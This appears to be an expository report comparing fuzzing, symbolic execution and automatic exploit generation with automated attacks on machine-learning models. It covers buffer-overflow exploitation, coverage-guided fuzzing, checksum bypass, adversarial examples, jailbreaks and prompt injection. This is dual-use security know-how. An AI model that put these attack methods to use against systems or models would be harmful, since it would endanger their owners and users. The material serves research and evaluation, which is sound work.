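# Fuzzing and automated exploit generation as precedents for automating attacks on machine learning

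## What an automated attack needs, in software and in machine learning

An attacker looks for an input that makes a program do something its owner forbids, or that makes a trained model produce a wrong or forbidden output. Software researchers have automated much of this search. Fuzzing tools run a program on enormous numbers of generated inputs and check for failures. Symbolic execution tools work out by logic which input would reach a given line of code, and automatic exploit generation tools turn a known flaw into a working attack. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between machines that did this kind of work without human help. Machine-learning researchers have tried to automate attacks on models, and on the protections around them, in a similar way.

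Not every attack is easy to automate. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) says that most new attacks on computer systems come from human ingenuity, except those that amount to a simple search problem, such as fuzzing or password cracking. Attacking image classifiers turned out to be such a problem, and algorithms that need little computation broke their defenses far more effectively than any person could. Attacking chatbots has mostly not reduced to simple search, and expert humans still routinely outdid the existing automated methods when the paper appeared.

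An attacking program needs a way to tell whether a failed attempt came closer than the one before, and a test for whether an attempt worked. This report is about the extent to which each is available when the target is a learned model, and which software security methods still work when one is missing.

### Bugs, vulnerabilities and exploits

Suppose a program in the language C asks for a name and stores it in a buffer, a block of memory set aside for it. The buffer holds 32 bytes, enough for 31 ordinary letters and the zero byte that marks the end of a text in C. The program copies whatever the user types into the buffer without checking the length. If the user types a name of 60 letters, the last 28 letters and the zero byte are written into whatever memory comes after the buffer. MITRE's *CWE-120*, the entry for this "classic" buffer overflow in a public catalogue of software weaknesses,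 has almost the same example, with an array of 20 characters and a last name of 24.

The missing length check is a bug, meaning a mistake in the code. It becomes a vulnerability only if an attacker can reach it and use it to make the system do something its owner forbids. The same code is a vulnerability on a web server that takes names from strangers, but not on a laptop where only the owner types names, because nobody there gains anything from the mistake.

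The effect of the 28 extra letters depends on what they overwrite. Close to such a buffer, C programs often store the return address, which is the place in memory where the processor should continue once the current routine has finished. If the letters overwrite it, the processor tries to continue at an address made of letters. There is usually nothing to run there, so the operating system shuts the program down. *Smashing The Stack For Fun And Profit*, published in 1996 by the pseudonymous Aleph One, describes such a return as jumping "to a random address". An attacker who picks the bytes carefully can control that address, and the program may then run instructions the attacker has chosen. An input that achieves this is called an exploit, because it uses the vulnerability to reach the attacker's goal rather than only triggering it.

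What an attacker can do beyond crashing the program depends on the protections around it. MITRE notes that buffer overflows generally lead to crashes and can often let an attacker run code. A compiler can place a check value (a canary) next to the return address and have the program stop if that value changes. An operating system can shuffle the positions of code in memory so that the attacker doesn't know which address to write, and a processor can block the execution of anything stored in a data region. None of these measures adds the missing length check, so the 60-letter name still crashes the program. To do more than that, an attacker has to find something else, often a second bug that discloses memory addresses.

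### Adversarial examples, learned defenses and language models

A trained model has no single faulty line for an attacker to look for. An image classifier is a function, f, with a great many numerical parameters, which a training procedure has adjusted until f gives the right label for most of a large set of pictures. It can still be wrong on pictures very close to those it gets right. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the model misclassifies it. For a picture x with true label y, the attacker's problem is this:

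find d such that f(x + d) ≠ y, where the size of d is at most e.

Here x is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each color value of each pixel, and d is a list of changes to those numbers. The usual measure of the size of d is the largest change to any single value, called the ℓ∞ norm. A common limit is e = 8/255. Image files store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change every value at once, each by at most eight steps up or down, or about 3% of the range.

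Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the limit rests on the assumption that a small enough change does not alter what the picture shows, so the right answer is still y and any other answer is the model's error. The attacker may also seek one chosen wrong label, such as "speed limit" for a picture of a stop sign, in what is called a targeted attack.

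A learned defense either is a trained model itself or is meant to make a trained model resist attack. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) sort most defenses of image classifiers into three kinds. Some train the classifier on adversarial examples so that it labels them correctly, some add a separate detector that rejects suspicious pictures, and some try to remove the perturbation from the picture before classifying it. An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defense, with full knowledge of how that defense works. In their 2019 guidance, Carlini and colleagues treat adaptive attacks as the only evaluation worth much, because standard attacks have settings tuned against older defenses and may fail on a new one for reasons unrelated to its strength.

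Language models brought two further kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce content it was trained to refuse. Prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. Nasr and colleagues describe a jailbreak as the user working against the model's designer, and a prompt injection as an outsider working against the user. The glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US standards institute NIST, defines "prompt injection" more broadly and calls the outsider's attack "indirect prompt injection".

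### The three parts of an automated attacker

Any program that automatically attacks software or machine learning systems can be divided into three parts. A generator produces candidate inputs. A feedback signal is information from failed attempts that the program uses to judge which ones came closer to succeeding. An exploit condition is a test the program can run to decide whether an attack has succeeded.

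People who build fuzzers already tend to separate generating inputs from judging the results. The survey *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) describes a generic fuzzer as a loop in which one function generates test cases, another runs them and applies a "bug oracle" that checks for violations of a security policy, and a third uses information from the runs to update the settings for the next round. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) grades the inputs and the oracle separately. It reports that "effectiveness" in the field meant, in practice, the quality of the inputs, usually measured by how much of the program's code they exercised. The field had no established word for the quality of the oracle, so the paper uses "efficacy". A fuzzer can do well on one and badly on the other, for example by exercising all of a program's code but failing to detect the bugs it triggers.

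For the 32-byte buffer, the generator can start from an ordinary name and alter it by swapping letters, deleting some or repeating a stretch. The usual feedback signal is coverage, a measure of how much of the program the tests have exercised. Suppose the program copies the name only after the user has chosen the right menu item and typed a valid date. Most random inputs get no further than the menu. A fuzzer that records coverage will detect that one input reached the date check, keep that input, and build its next attempts on it. Coverage is of little further help once the attempts reach the copying code. A name of five letters and a name of 31 letters run the same lines and both finish normally, although the longer one nearly fills the buffer. The fuzzer then has to rely on making many quick attempts. The simplest exploit condition is the operating system's report that the program has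 crashed. A crash reveals the flaw, but a machine that is to produce exploits needs a stricter test, such as whether the processor has jumped to an address that the attacker chose.

With the picture, the generator proposes a list of changes d. The feedback is much richer here. The model has a loss, a number that measures how far its output is from the right answer, which training lowers and the attacker tries to raise. The gradient of the loss gives, for every pixel value, the direction that raises the loss and how steeply the loss will respond. The attacker moves each value a small step in that direction, trims any change that exceeds 8/255, and repeats. Even a failed attempt, which leaves the label "cat" in place, yields thousands of numbers that help the attacker choose what to try next. Checking the exploit condition takes one run of the model and two comparisons, to see whether every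 change is within the limit and whether the label differs from y.

Without such a signal, the search would be hopeless in any hard case. A small picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 color values. If each can take up to 17 permitted settings, the number of possible variants is about 3,780 digits long. Random trials reveal little about a space of that size. Carlini and colleagues give a simpler calculation in their 2019 paper. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

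How much feedback an attacker gets depends on access. An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute gradients. One who can only send queries may see the model's scores for each possible answer, or may see only the final answer and be unable to tell which of two failed attempts came closer. Feedback is harder to use with text, even with full access, because there are no intermediate values between one word and the next, and Nasr and colleagues find that small changes in wording can shift a model's behavior in large and unpredictable ways.

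A defense can also make the gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking. An attacker who suspects this can switch to a different loss, or query the model for labels and use them to reconstruct the missing information. An attack that stalls is therefore weak evidence of safety, since poor feedback may be the reason it never met the exploit condition.

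### What an exploit condition has to settle

A program can test almost anything, but the result is useful only if it bears on security. That depends on whether the input is allowed, whether it succeeded, and whether its success means that the defense is broken.

A memory error shows at once that the input succeeded. Writing past the end of a buffer breaks a rule that holds for every C program, so the test doesn't depend on what the program is for. It also doesn't have to wait for a crash, because a sanitizer, a set of checks compiled into the program, can stop it at the moment of the forbidden operation. The *Secure by Design Alert* from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recommends running tests with such tools and says that they detect many memory errors, though not all. Whether the input was allowed depends on the setting. A length limit in the web form would not exclude the 60-letter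 name, because an attacker can bypass the form and send the name straight to the server. If only the administrator can enter names, the finding is worth far less. A crash also doesn't show whether the attacker got past the defense. If a canary stopped the program, the defense worked, and the attacker took down the server without running a single instruction on it.

For a bounded attack on a picture, a program can check by arithmetic whether the input was allowed and whether it succeeded, without anyone looking at the picture. This is possible partly because of how researchers set up the problem. They use the limit of 8/255 as a stand-in for "looks the same", and Carlini and colleagues concede in their 2019 paper that limits of this type are "highly limited" as a description of real attackers. Someone trying to get a malicious program past a learned detector, for example, doesn't care how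 small the change is as long as the program still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues still defend the limits because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions, and because experiments can refute a precise claim.

Showing that the defense is broken takes more than one misclassified picture. Defenses of this kind usually make a claim about robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. If a defense claims 60% robust accuracy on 1,000 pictures, an attacker has to get more than 400 of them misclassified to contradict the claim. The attack must also stay inside the threat model, the defense's own statement of which attackers it is meant to withstand. If the designers promised to resist changes up to a certain size on one measure, a success with changes limited by some other measure may be useful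 to know about, but it "is not a break of the defense". In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues also warn that a successful attack on one of the implementations they collected is not a definitive break of the method, since they may have run a simplified version or chosen poor settings.

A harmful-looking answer from a chatbot does not by itself settle any of the three questions. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that attacks on language models have no counterpart to the 8/255 limit, since any text might draw out a forbidden reply. Not every such text is interesting, though. A user who pastes in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it has discovered nothing. It is also unclear whether an attack has succeeded, because "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers commonly use a judge model, a second language model that classifies the output as harmful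 or not, but there is considerable dispute over these verdicts. People without special training also struggle to tell whether a set of dangerous instructions would work. The state of the defense is even harder to establish, since the company has seldom made a precise claim that the answer could contradict, and it may change the model within a week without announcing it.

Rando and colleagues themselves consider the reply that the old problems may have been well defined because they were toy problems, and that the new ones are less so because researchers have finally turned to real security. That may well be right, but it only explains why the test is missing and doesn't provide one. They suggest that researchers who want to measure progress should deliberately define narrower problems, and say the field could have studied jailbreaks limited to a fixed-length prefix, for example.

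Success is easier to check automatically in prompt injection than in a jailbreak, because the attacker's goal is often a concrete action. If the goal is to send an email that the user never asked for, for example, a program can check whether the email was sent. The possible inputs are still as unbounded as in a jailbreak.

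## Fuzzing and the crash as a test of success

### Random characters and UNIX utilities

Fuzzing began without a feedback signal. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) recount that one of them was working from home over a telephone line on a stormy night, and the rain added stray characters to his commands. He had expected the stray characters, but was surprised that they crashed the programs he was using, including some basic operating system tools. The three then tried to crash programs deliberately by feeding them random characters.

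Their generator, a program named fuzz, printed streams of random characters. A second program passed these streams to programs that need terminal input, such as text editors. For ordinary utilities, they used twelve kinds of stream, which varied in length (1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 characters) and in whether they included unprintable characters and the zero byte. A script ran each utility on each stream and looked for a core file, the copy of a program's memory that UNIX saves after a crash. A program also failed if it hung, which usually meant that it was still stuck after five minutes.

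They tested 88 utilities, though no single system had all of them. Even on IBM's AIX, which had been through commercial testing, 12 of 49 utilities (24.5%) crashed or hung. This was the lowest share among the six systems they tested fully. The highest was 25 of 75 (33.3%), on a Hewlett-Packard machine.

One of the most common causes was a missing length check like the one behind the 32-byte name buffer. Several programs read their input with gets, a library routine that cannot limit the input's length. The Internet worm of 1988 had used the same routine to break into machines. Other causes were more unusual. The equation formatter assumed that every character code fits in seven bits, so a larger code turned into a negative number and sent the program outside its table. When the unit converter caught an arithmetic error, it added one to its error count and returned to the faulty step, which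 repeated the error in an endless loop.

Miller and colleagues used what they call "a coarse notion of correctness", in which a program passed if it ended normally, whatever it printed. Three people could therefore test 88 programs without specifying what each one should do. But the result depended on the machine. Some programs followed a null pointer, which holds address zero to show that it points at nothing. These programs stopped at once on a Sun 4, but on a VAX they read whatever was stored at address zero and continued, so the same bug could count as a failure on one computer and go unnoticed on another.

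Programmers had known about such crashes for years. Douglas McIlroy, in a message that McVoy (2022) quotes on a Unix history mailing list, recalls that Dennis Ritchie once fed a 2,000-character line to every program in the main system directory. Many crashed, and nobody was motivated to fix them. Repeats of the 1990 study found the problem smaller but still there. Miller, Koski and colleagues (1995) saw a clear improvement on all the systems they could compare, but failure rates were still significant. *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, a more recent repeat, reports crashes or hangs in 9 of 74 utilities on Linux, 12 of 76 on MacOS and 15 of 78 on FreeBSD, or between 12% and 19%.

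### The coverage loop in AFL

Random characters rarely get past a program's first checks, and American Fuzzy Lop (AFL) popularized coverage feedback as a remedy. *Historical Notes*, distributed with AFL's successor, AFL++, traces the idea mainly to Tavis Ormandy's experiments in 2007. He measured which blocks of code each file in a large collection exercised, then used the files with the best coverage as starting points for conventional fuzzing. AFL measures coverage after every run.

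AFL++'s *Technical Details* explains how AFL records a program's moves from one branch point to the next, which fuzzing researchers call edges. When someone compiles the target program, AFL inserts a few instructions at every branch point, where the program can continue in more than one way. Each point has a random number. During a run, the inserted code combines the numbers of the current and previous points to find the edge's cell in a 64-kilobyte table, then adds one to that cell. Runs through A, B, C, D, E and A, B, D, C, E visit the same five blocks, but their edges differ. Two edges sometimes share a cell, which happens to about 7% of edges in a program with 10,000 branches and 30% in one with 50,000.

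The user supplies one or more seed files, and AFL puts them in a queue. It takes a file from the queue and first changes it systematically, by flipping bits one after another, adding and subtracting small numbers, and writing in values that often cause errors, such as zero or the largest possible integer. Later it applies several random changes to the same file and splices files together.

After each run, AFL compares the table with its record of earlier runs. If the run took a new edge, AFL adds the changed file to the queue to be changed again. If the run took only familiar edges, AFL discards the file, even if their order was new. AFL saves files that crash the program separately for a person to examine. It does not analyze why a particular change reached new code. It makes changes almost blindly and progresses by selecting which files to keep.

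AFL also keeps a file if the number of times the program takes an edge moves into a new range. The ranges are 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. These counts give AFL some guidance on the name buffer, which a plain record of executed lines does not. If the program copies the letters in its own loop, names of 5 and 20 letters fall into different ranges, so AFL keeps the longer name and mutates it further.

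The same document compares the method with blind fuzzing on GNU patch, a program that applies lists of changes to text files. Each session began with a dummy text file that reached 163 edges.

| What guided the fuzzer | Blocks reached | Edges reached |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, one round | 182 | 205 |
| Nothing, about as many rounds as the guided sessions | 228 | 265 |
| New blocks | 855 | 1,130 |
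| New edges | 1,452 | 2,070 |
| New edges and new count ranges | 1,765 | 2,597 |

Running the blind fuzzer for longer helped little, while adding feedback increased its coverage about tenfold. These are the developers' own figures for one program, and the gap was much smaller in a second experiment that started from a valid file, where blind fuzzing reached 1,409 edges and AFL reached 2,040. Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues point out in *Registered Report* that many of AFL's internal design choices had gone untested even though a research field had built on them.

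### A four-byte constant and a checksum

The size of the gain depends on whether the program responds differently to partly correct input. Suppose the program rejects any file that doesn't begin with a particular four-byte constant. Four bytes can take 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, different values, so a generator that guesses all four at once has a 1 in 2^32 chance per try. At 1,000 tries a second, it would need almost 50 days to make 2^32 guesses.

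Now suppose the program compares one byte at a time and stops at the first mismatch. A file with the right first byte reaches the second comparison, which is a new edge, so the fuzzer saves the file and can keep the first byte fixed while it varies the second. If it tries the values in order, it needs at most 256 tries for each byte, and so at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries for all four. At the same speed, that takes about a second. Without the reward for new edges, it could need as many as 256⁴ tries.

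A real fuzzer needs more tries than this because it has no information about which bytes matter. Even trying all 256 values at each of 1,000 positions in the file four times would take only about a million runs, or 17 minutes.

Many programs, however, read the four bytes as a single number and compare them all at once. A file with three correct bytes then takes the same branch as a file with none, so each random guess again has a 1 in 2^32 chance of being right. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) lists two research fuzzers, Steelix and Angora, that add code to the program to expose this partial progress. A simpler solution is to start with a seed file that already contains the constant.

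A checksum is harder to get past. Suppose the last four bytes of a file hold a number that the program recomputes from all the other bytes, and the program rejects the file if the two numbers differ. If the fuzzer changes one byte in the middle of a valid file, the stored number is wrong, and the program rejects the file before parsing the changed part. The program rejects nearly every other altered file too, and only about 1 in 2^32 gets through by luck. A change that would have overflowed a buffer produces the same edges as a harmless one, so the fuzzer discards both. Comparing the checksum byte by byte would not help, because the valid seed file has already taken all four of those branches, and the fuzzer would discard a file with a partly correct checksum.

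Testers usually deal with a checksum check by removing it. They can compile the program without it, and Klees and colleagues describe a tool, T-Fuzz, that removes such checks automatically. An attacker who finds a crash this way must then add the right checksum to the file before sending it to the real program. This takes one calculation, since anyone can compute a checksum. If the program checked a digital signature instead, the attacker could not produce a valid one without the secret key. Other tools leave the check in place and pass it to a constraint solver.

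### Sanitizers and engineered crashes

Fuzzing also depends on the failure being visible. If someone types a name of 32 letters into the 32-byte buffer, only the closing zero byte lands outside it. Often that byte overwrites something unimportant and the program finishes normally. Reading past the end of an array is even less visible because, as Klees and colleagues note, it crashes a program only if it reaches memory that the system has not assigned to that program.

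AddressSanitizer, which researchers at Google presented in 2012, detects these errors as the program runs. The compiler leaves guarded gaps around each buffer and inserts a check before the program's reads and writes. The tool records which bytes the program may currently use, and if an access touches any other byte, it stops the program and reports where this happened. The 32-letter name therefore stops the program on the first try. The tool also keeps released memory out of use for a while to catch code that still uses a buffer after releasing it.

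UNIX already crashed programs for some operations, and engineers extended this test of success by deciding which others should count as crashes. Counting memory errors is easy to defend, since they are wrong in any C program. But the definition can be stretched too far. In *SoK*, a review of fuzzing research, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the results of MemLock, a fuzzer that looks for inputs that exhaust a program's memory. On one target, they got the claimed crashes only after lowering the limit on the program's stack, a region of working memory. The original experimenters had also lowered the limit but did not report this in their paper. Whereas a sanitizer exposes errors already in the program, these crashes resulted from the experimenters' own change to the limit.

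Once memory errors were turned into crashes, fuzzing could run unattended and at scale, as Google's OSS-Fuzz service does for open-source software. Five months after the launch, Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017) announcement reported 10 trillion test inputs a day on 47 projects and more than 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential security vulnerabilities. According to its project page, by May 2025 the service had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects.

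Most security flaws other than memory errors never cause a crash. A billing site that shows one customer another customer's invoices makes no memory error and completes every request normally, so a fuzzer could send the request that exposes the invoices repeatedly and report nothing. To catch the flaw, someone has to write a test that specifies who may see which invoice, and that test will be no use for another program. Some logic errors do have more general tests. If two programs should read a file the same way, a fuzzer can run both and report any difference. Google's list of OSS-Fuzz announcements also includes work in 2021 on detecting Log4Shell, a flaw in a Java logging library that let attackers run code without any memory error. The flaw was already public by then, so the engineers knew what the detector should look for.

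### From crashes to bugs

A fuzzer that runs for a day can produce thousands of crashing files, and many of them may have the same cause. For example, if a long name overflows a buffer, every name that is long enough is a separate crashing input. AFL therefore tries to filter out duplicates. It counts a crash as unique if the run took an edge that no earlier crash had taken, or lacked an edge that all earlier crashes had taken. However, AFL counts one bug as two crashes if the program can reach the faulty routine by two routes.

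Klees and colleagues measured how far off the count can be. They took 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL and a variant, AFLFast, had produced for cxxfilt, a small tool that decodes the names in compiled C++ programs. Developers had kept fixing cxxfilt for years after the tested version, so the researchers built 812 versions, one for every relevant change, and ran every input on each. When an input stopped crashing at a certain change, they counted that change as the fix. They compiled each version with sanitizers so that a bug would not seem fixed merely because the bad memory access now landed somewhere harmless, and they read the fixes to check that each repaired only one bug. Nine fixes accounted for all but about a hundred of the inputs.

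Another common filter compares the chain of routines active when the program crashed. It did much better, with 595 groups for the nine bugs, but it also made the opposite mistake of mixing inputs from different bugs, in about 16% of the groups. One bug had produced only two crashing inputs, compared with 31,103 for the bug with the most. Both looked like crashes from some other bug, so a person who relied on the filter could have thrown away the only evidence of it.

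Even a correct count of bugs doesn't show how many of them an attacker could use. Whether a crash is exploitable is often ambiguous, according to AFL++'s documentation, and AFL has a mode to help people investigate. The mode alters a file that crashes the program and keeps only the changes that still cause a crash, which gives a person a range of related failures to examine. It does not determine whether any of them would let an attacker take control.

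Software maintainers often ignore or reject the vulnerabilities that fuzzing researchers report. Researchers often cite CVEs, the public identifiers for reported vulnerabilities, as evidence that a new fuzzer works. Schloegel and colleagues followed up 339 CVEs claimed by 35 fuzzing papers. Maintainers had fixed or acknowledged 43% of them and ignored 20%. Another 11% were invalid, for example because the report was a duplicate or the maintainer denied that there was a bug. The remaining 26% were still sealed, so outsiders could not check them. The ignored reports included memory leaks in programs such as assemblers, which run briefly on a developer's own computer and face no attacker. In one case, six CVEs referred to the same bug.

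The 43% is a lower bound, since some of the sealed reports may be sound, and a maintainer who has abandoned a project will ignore real vulnerabilities too. Still, researchers had chosen to advertise these findings. A crash reliably shows that something is wrong with the program, but deciding whether it affects anyone's security took a person who knew how people use the program, and that judgment was not automated with the rest of the work.

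### Which fuzzer is better

The same confusion between crashes and bugs affected research on improving fuzzers. Klees and colleagues examined the experiments in 32 papers from 2012 to 2018 and found that every one lacked something important. More than half did not report how many times they had run each fuzzer, which probably means once. To see whether this mattered, Klees and colleagues compared AFL and AFLFast on five programs, usually with at least 30 runs of 24 hours for each setting. The experiments took more than 50,000 hours of processor time.

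The comparison between the fuzzers AFL and AFLFast depended on how the experiment was run and what it counted. On nm, which lists the names in a compiled program, one run of AFL found over 1,200 crashing inputs and one run of AFLFast found about 800, but over 30 runs the medians were 448 for AFL and 1,239 for AFLFast. AFLFast's advantage depended on starting with an empty seed file. With one small valid file instead, the medians were 23 and 24. With three other files, AFLFast was ahead after six hours and AFL after 24. On cxxfilt, counting bugs instead of crashing inputs reduced AFLFast's large lead to a difference that could have been due to chance.

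Klees and colleagues also ran AFL on the video program FFmpeg with its coverage tracking turned off. With an empty seed, this blind version found no crashes, while ordinary AFL had a median of 382.5. With a valid video as the seed, the blind version found 5,000 and ordinary AFL found 102. The result shows that the benefit of coverage feedback depends on the quality of the seed file. It doesn't show that blind fuzzing is better, because these are counts of crashing inputs and the 5,000 may well come from a handful of bugs. Klees and colleagues recommend judging fuzzers by the bugs they find, preferably in programs whose bugs are already known, and using coverage only as a secondary measure.

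*My Fuzzer Beats Them All! (2021)* presents further experiments on how evaluation settings affect the outcome, and a method for combining many results into one ranking. But practice changed slowly. Schloegel and colleagues reviewed 150 papers published between 2018 and 2023, and 63% of them contained no statistical test. Another 15% used the standard one, the Mann-Whitney test, with five runs or fewer. This test compares only the rank order of the two fuzzers' results. With three runs each, there are 20 possible orders, and in two of them all the results of one fuzzer lie above all those of the other. Two identical fuzzers would produce such a split 10% of the time, so three runs can never reach the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test, however large the difference.

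Schloegel and colleagues also tried to reproduce parts of eight papers and could not fully confirm the claims of any. DARWIN, which won a distinguished paper award, uses an evolutionary method to choose how to change its inputs. Its paper reported the highest median coverage on 15 of 19 programs, but the replication found this on 4 of 18. When Schloegel and colleagues replaced the evolutionary method with random choices, they found no significant difference. FuzzJIT's paper claimed 16% to 33% more coverage than a rival fuzzer on three JavaScript engines, but in the replication FuzzJIT covered 2% to 12% less. Schloegel and colleagues suspect that the original comparison used an outdated version of the rival.

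In another case, the fuzzer FishFuzz took its feedback from a build that recorded coverage in the sanitizer's own checks as well as in the program. Its developers then used this build to score every fuzzer in the comparison. The other fuzzers' feedback had not included the sanitizer's checks, so they had not kept files for exercising them. On the program the replication examined most closely, FishFuzz led by 8.44% with this build and by 1.69% with a neutral one.

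Schloegel and colleagues chose the eight papers because the experiments had caught their attention, not at random, so the failure rate is weak evidence about the field as a whole. The individual cases are more useful. Fuzzers use coverage to guide their search, but many researchers had also used it to score the results, even though a fuzzer can increase coverage without finding more bugs. MemLock's evaluation used unique crashes as a score in the same way. It reported significantly more of them for MemLock than for AFL on three programs, where MemLock had found three bugs and AFL four.

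### The price of the next bug

If fuzzing mostly consists of making many attempts, more computers should find more bugs. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured this effect on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They found that twice the machines will find the same vulnerabilities in half the time, but finding each additional vulnerability within a fixed time requires multiplying the number of machines.

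Their explanation begins with a fuzzer that draws inputs at random. If the chance that one input triggers bug i is p_i, the number of different bugs it can expect to have found after n inputs is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n].

The term (1 − p_i)^n is the chance that n inputs all miss bug i, so each bracket is the chance that at least one of them has found it. Suppose a random input triggers one bug in a program once in a thousand tries, a second once in ten thousand, a third once in a hundred thousand, and so on. Finding the first takes about a thousand inputs, and each later bug takes ten times as many as the one before. Ten times as many machines therefore find roughly one more bug in the same time. They also find any bug that the fuzzer could already find in a tenth of the time.

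Böhme and Falk simulated hundreds of machines by recording ordinary fuzzing runs and dividing the time stamps, so that an event after 512 minutes counts as happening after one minute on 512 machines. Their result that more machines find known bugs proportionally faster therefore follows from the method. The data do show that finding new bugs takes exponentially more machines. On a Google test suite of 25 programs, each doubling of the machines added a roughly constant number of vulnerabilities. In practice even more machines would be needed, because the calculation assumes that they can share their findings without delay. The growth was not smooth in at least one case. On libxml2, a library for reading XML files, coverage began to grow faster after a long run and then settled into a new, steeper line.

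They illustrate the consequence with an imagined case in which Google has fuzzed its software on 25,000 machines for a month and stopped finding bugs. Google moves to 2.5 million machines, finds five critical bugs in a month, and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer and 250 million machines would then find at most five more. This favors whoever fuzzes first and fixes the bugs they find, provided the attacker's fuzzer is no better.

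The law holds only for a given fuzzer, and changing the feedback can change the chances of success. In the four-byte constant example, rewarding each correct byte reduced the search from 2^32 tries to 2^10. An attacker guessing blindly would need about four million machines to match that speed.

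## Automatic exploit generation by constraint solving

A fuzzer has to find the four-byte constant by trial, even though the constant is in the program's code. Symbolic execution takes the conditions an input must meet from the code and passes them to a constraint solver, which finds values that satisfy them or shows that none exist. Researchers used this method to find bugs, and from about 2008 they also tried adding the attacker's goal to the conditions, so that the solver's answer would be a working exploit.

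### One formula for each path

Take a program that reads two whole numbers, x and y, neither of them negative. Its buffer has 100 places, numbered 0 to 99.

```
1  read x and y
2  if x > 99:
3      y = y + 3
4  if y == 50:
5      buffer[x] = 0
```

A symbolic execution tool runs this program without choosing values for x and y. The condition in line 2 could be true or false, so the tool makes two copies of the run and records x > 99 for one and x ≤ 99 for the other. In the copy with x > 99, line 3 replaces y with the expression y + 3. Both copies split again at line 4, which gives four paths. For each path, the solver looks for values of x and y that satisfy all the conditions the tool recorded.

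| Lines the path runs | Formula | A solver's answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | x ≤ 99 and y ≠ 50 | x = 0, y = 0 | Ends normally |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | x ≤ 99 and y = 50 | x = 0, y = 50 | Writes inside the buffer |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | x > 99 and y + 3 ≠ 50 | x = 100, y = 0 | Ends normally |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | x > 99 and y + 3 = 50 | x = 100, y = 47 | Writes past the end |

The inputs (0, 50) and (100, 0) together cover every line and edge without causing a failure. Coverage would give a fuzzer that had both no further guidance, and a near miss such as x = 100 and y = 46 would look like any other harmless input. The solver can calculate y = 47 directly from the formula, without near misses to guide it.

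A solver can also show that no input can follow a particular path. If line 4 tested whether x equals 5, the copy with x > 99 could never reach line 5, and the tool would stop exploring that path. Fuzzing cannot show this in general, however long it runs.

The main difficulty is the growth in the number of paths, which researchers call path explosion. Each branch that tests a new part of the input can double the number of paths, so n independent branches give up to 2^n. Forty branches can give about a trillion. Loops add even more paths. For example, a loop that copies a name until it reaches the closing zero byte tests every character, and the tool splits at each test, creating a path for every length the name could have.

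### Finding bugs with KLEE and SAGE

KLEE, a symbolic execution tool from Stanford, uses a constraint solver at every dangerous operation to check whether any input on the current path could make the operation fail. For a division, this check covers every divisor the path allows, whereas a test run with the divisor 7 shows only that 7 works. If the solver finds a bad value, KLEE saves the input, and a person can confirm the bug by running the ordinary program on it.

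Cadar, Dunbar and Engler (2008) ran their tool KLEE on 452 programs and found 56 serious bugs. Ten were in Coreutils, the GNU project's basic UNIX utilities, and three of these had gone unnoticed for more than 15 years. GNU utilities had done better than commercial ones when tested with random characters in 1995, so simple fuzzing had probably already found the easier bugs. After about 89 hours, KLEE's tests covered more of the code than the tests the Coreutils developers had written over 15 years.

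Path explosion affected even these small programs. With a gigabyte of memory, KLEE held as many as 95,982 unfinished paths at once for hostid, a utility that prints a machine's identifying number. The average peak across the utilities was 51,385.

Microsoft's SAGE records a program's run on a valid file and collects the conditions that the run placed on the file's contents (Godefroid, Levin and Molnar, 2008, *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing*). It then reverses the conditions one at a time. For each, a constraint solver looks for a file that meets the earlier conditions but takes the other branch at that point. If the program rejected a file because its first four bytes differed from a constant, the solver can find the correct bytes in one step from the reversed condition.

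Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar's *Billions and Billions of Constraints* gives figures for one such round on a large Office application with a 47-kilobyte file. The program executed about 1.5 billion instructions, from which SAGE collected 25,958 conditions to reverse. The solver showed that 22,978 of the reversals were impossible and produced a new file for each of the other 2,980. The round took about an hour. SAGE then runs the new files, ranks them by how many new instructions they exercise, and begins again with the best one, so it still relies on coverage to choose which path to work on next.

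SAGE had used more than 500 machine-years of computing by 2013. By Microsoft's own count, it found about a third of all the bugs that file fuzzing uncovered during the development of Windows 7. Microsoft usually ran SAGE last, after methods that needed less computing had missed those bugs, so the figure is a reasonable indication of what constraint solving added. SAGE's output was a list of bugs, and someone still had to work out which of them an attacker could use.

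### Starting from a patch or a crash

A patch reveals the flaw it repairs. Suppose a company adds the missing length check to the program with the 32-byte buffer. Anyone who compares the old and new versions can see the check, and a solver can look for an input that reaches the check and fails it. That input triggers the flaw on a machine without the patch.

David Brumley and three colleagues automated this method in 2008 and called it automatic patch-based exploit generation. They counted an input as an exploit if it violated the safety check that the patch had added. In *AEG* (2011), Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues, including Brumley, note that the 2008 team speculated about taking over a machine this way but didn't demonstrate it. The 2008 inputs therefore don't count as exploits in the sense used here.

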